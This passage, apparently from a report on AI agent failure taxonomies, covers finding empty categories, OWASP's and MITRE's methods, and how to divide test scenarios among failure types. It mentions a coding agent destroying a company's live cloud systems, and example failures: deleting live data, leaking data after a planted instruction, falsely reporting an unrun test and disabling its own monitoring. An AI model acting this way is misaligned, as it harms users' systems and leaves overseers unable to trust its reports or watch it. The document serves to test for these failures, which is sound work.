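If a taxonomy has several dimensions, combining them can reveal some of its missing categories. ROGUE-AI's ten settings and nine root causes make 90 combinations, and 52 have no incidents. A team could remove the implausible ones from these 52 and keep the rest as reserved leaves, marked as having no known case. Each would need a definition and at least a few test scenarios, so that the team can classify the first real case without waiting for the next version of the taxonomy.

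A combination can be empty even though the failure has happened. In one ROGUE-AI incident, the coding agent Claude Code destroyed the cloud systems that ran a company's live site, and the catalogue lists the cause as acting on the wrong target. The combination of cloud operations and wrong target is still empty, so the labellers must have put the incident under another setting, presumably coding. The team should therefore search neighbouring categories before it reserves a leaf.

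This method can only recombine known ideas. To find a new root cause, somebody has to ask what the agent can now do that it couldn't before, or ask people who work with agents what they have seen.

### Asking practitioners

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which is separate from its list for agents, draws eight categories from test data and two from a survey of practitioners. The data cover more than 2.8 million applications but mostly show flaws that automated tools can find. Researchers may need years to turn a newly understood weakness into a test that works at scale, so a list based only on data would always be out of date.

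Two categories show what the survey adds. Respondents overwhelmingly named software supply chain failures as a top concern. This category has the fewest occurrences in the test data, but known flaws of this kind have the highest average scores for ease of attack and impact. This separate evidence supports the respondents' judgement, at least on severity. Respondents also voted to keep the category for security logging and alerting failures, which OWASP says "will always be underrepresented in the data". For agents, the closest equivalent is a failure that hides other failures, such as a false report of success.

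By contrast, MITRE, which maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), calculates its list of the most dangerous software weaknesses from published flaws. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) reports using 39,080 records from one year. Such a list is easier to reproduce, but a weakness that testers rarely find is unlikely to rank highly.

Surveys can be biased because practitioners read the same headlines as everyone else. OWASP limits this effect by letting its survey fill only two of the ten places on its list. An agent taxonomy could also limit how many leaves come from a survey, and mark which ones do. It would be most useful to ask respondents to describe a failure that no existing leaf covers, since ranking a fixed list can't reveal a new type.

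OWASP also measures the share of applications with a flaw. An application with four instances counts the same as one with 4,000, so repeated findings in one product can't inflate a category.

### How many scenarios each leaf should get

If developers allocate test scenarios based on past incidents, taxonomy leaves with no incidents will get none. It is better to allocate them based on how much harm each failure could do and how uncertain the developer is about the agent's failure rate. The developer can measure this uncertainty by running a small pilot test and taking the width of the 95% range around the result.

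Suppose a developer has 400 scenarios to divide among four leaves. The developer first gives each leaf 40, then divides the other 240 in proportion to each leaf's severity multiplied by the width of its range. The figures are invented, and the ranges use Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate them.

| Leaf | Past records | Severity (1–10) | Pilot failures | Width of range, in points | Scenarios by records | Scenarios by severity and uncertainty |
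|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes live data | 30 | 10 | 2 of 40 | 15 | 120 | 107 |
| Leaks data after a planted instruction | 60 | 6 | 4 of 200 | 4 | 240 | 51 |
| Reports a test that never ran | 10 | 2 | 10 of 20 | 40 | 40 | 76 |
| Disables its own monitoring (reserved) | 0 | 10 | 0 of 10 | 28 | 0 | 166 |

For the first leaf, severity times width is 10 × 15 = 150. The four products add up to 534, so the leaf gets 40 + 240 × 150/534, or 107 scenarios. Planted instructions lose most of their share because the developer has already tested them 200 times and knows the failure rate fairly well.

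The severity scores are judgements, and they affect the shares. If the developer rated disabled monitoring at 5 instead of 10, its share would fall from 166 to 125, which is still far more than the zero it would get based on past records.

The scenarios within a leaf should also differ. In ROGUE-AI's tests, differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, compared with 18% for root causes and 2% for models. Testing a hundred different situations therefore reveals much more than running ten situations ten times each.

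Training scenarios need a different rule, because extra training helps little where the agent already behaves well. For these, the developer can replace the width of the range with the measured failure rate. In the example, false test reports would then get the largest share despite their low severity, because the agent failed half of the pilot scenarios.

The developer should recalculate the test allocation after each round. If the agent passed all 166 new scenarios on disabled monitoring, the range for that leaf would narrow from 28 points to about 2. The developer could then move most of that leaf's scenarios to other leaves in the next round.
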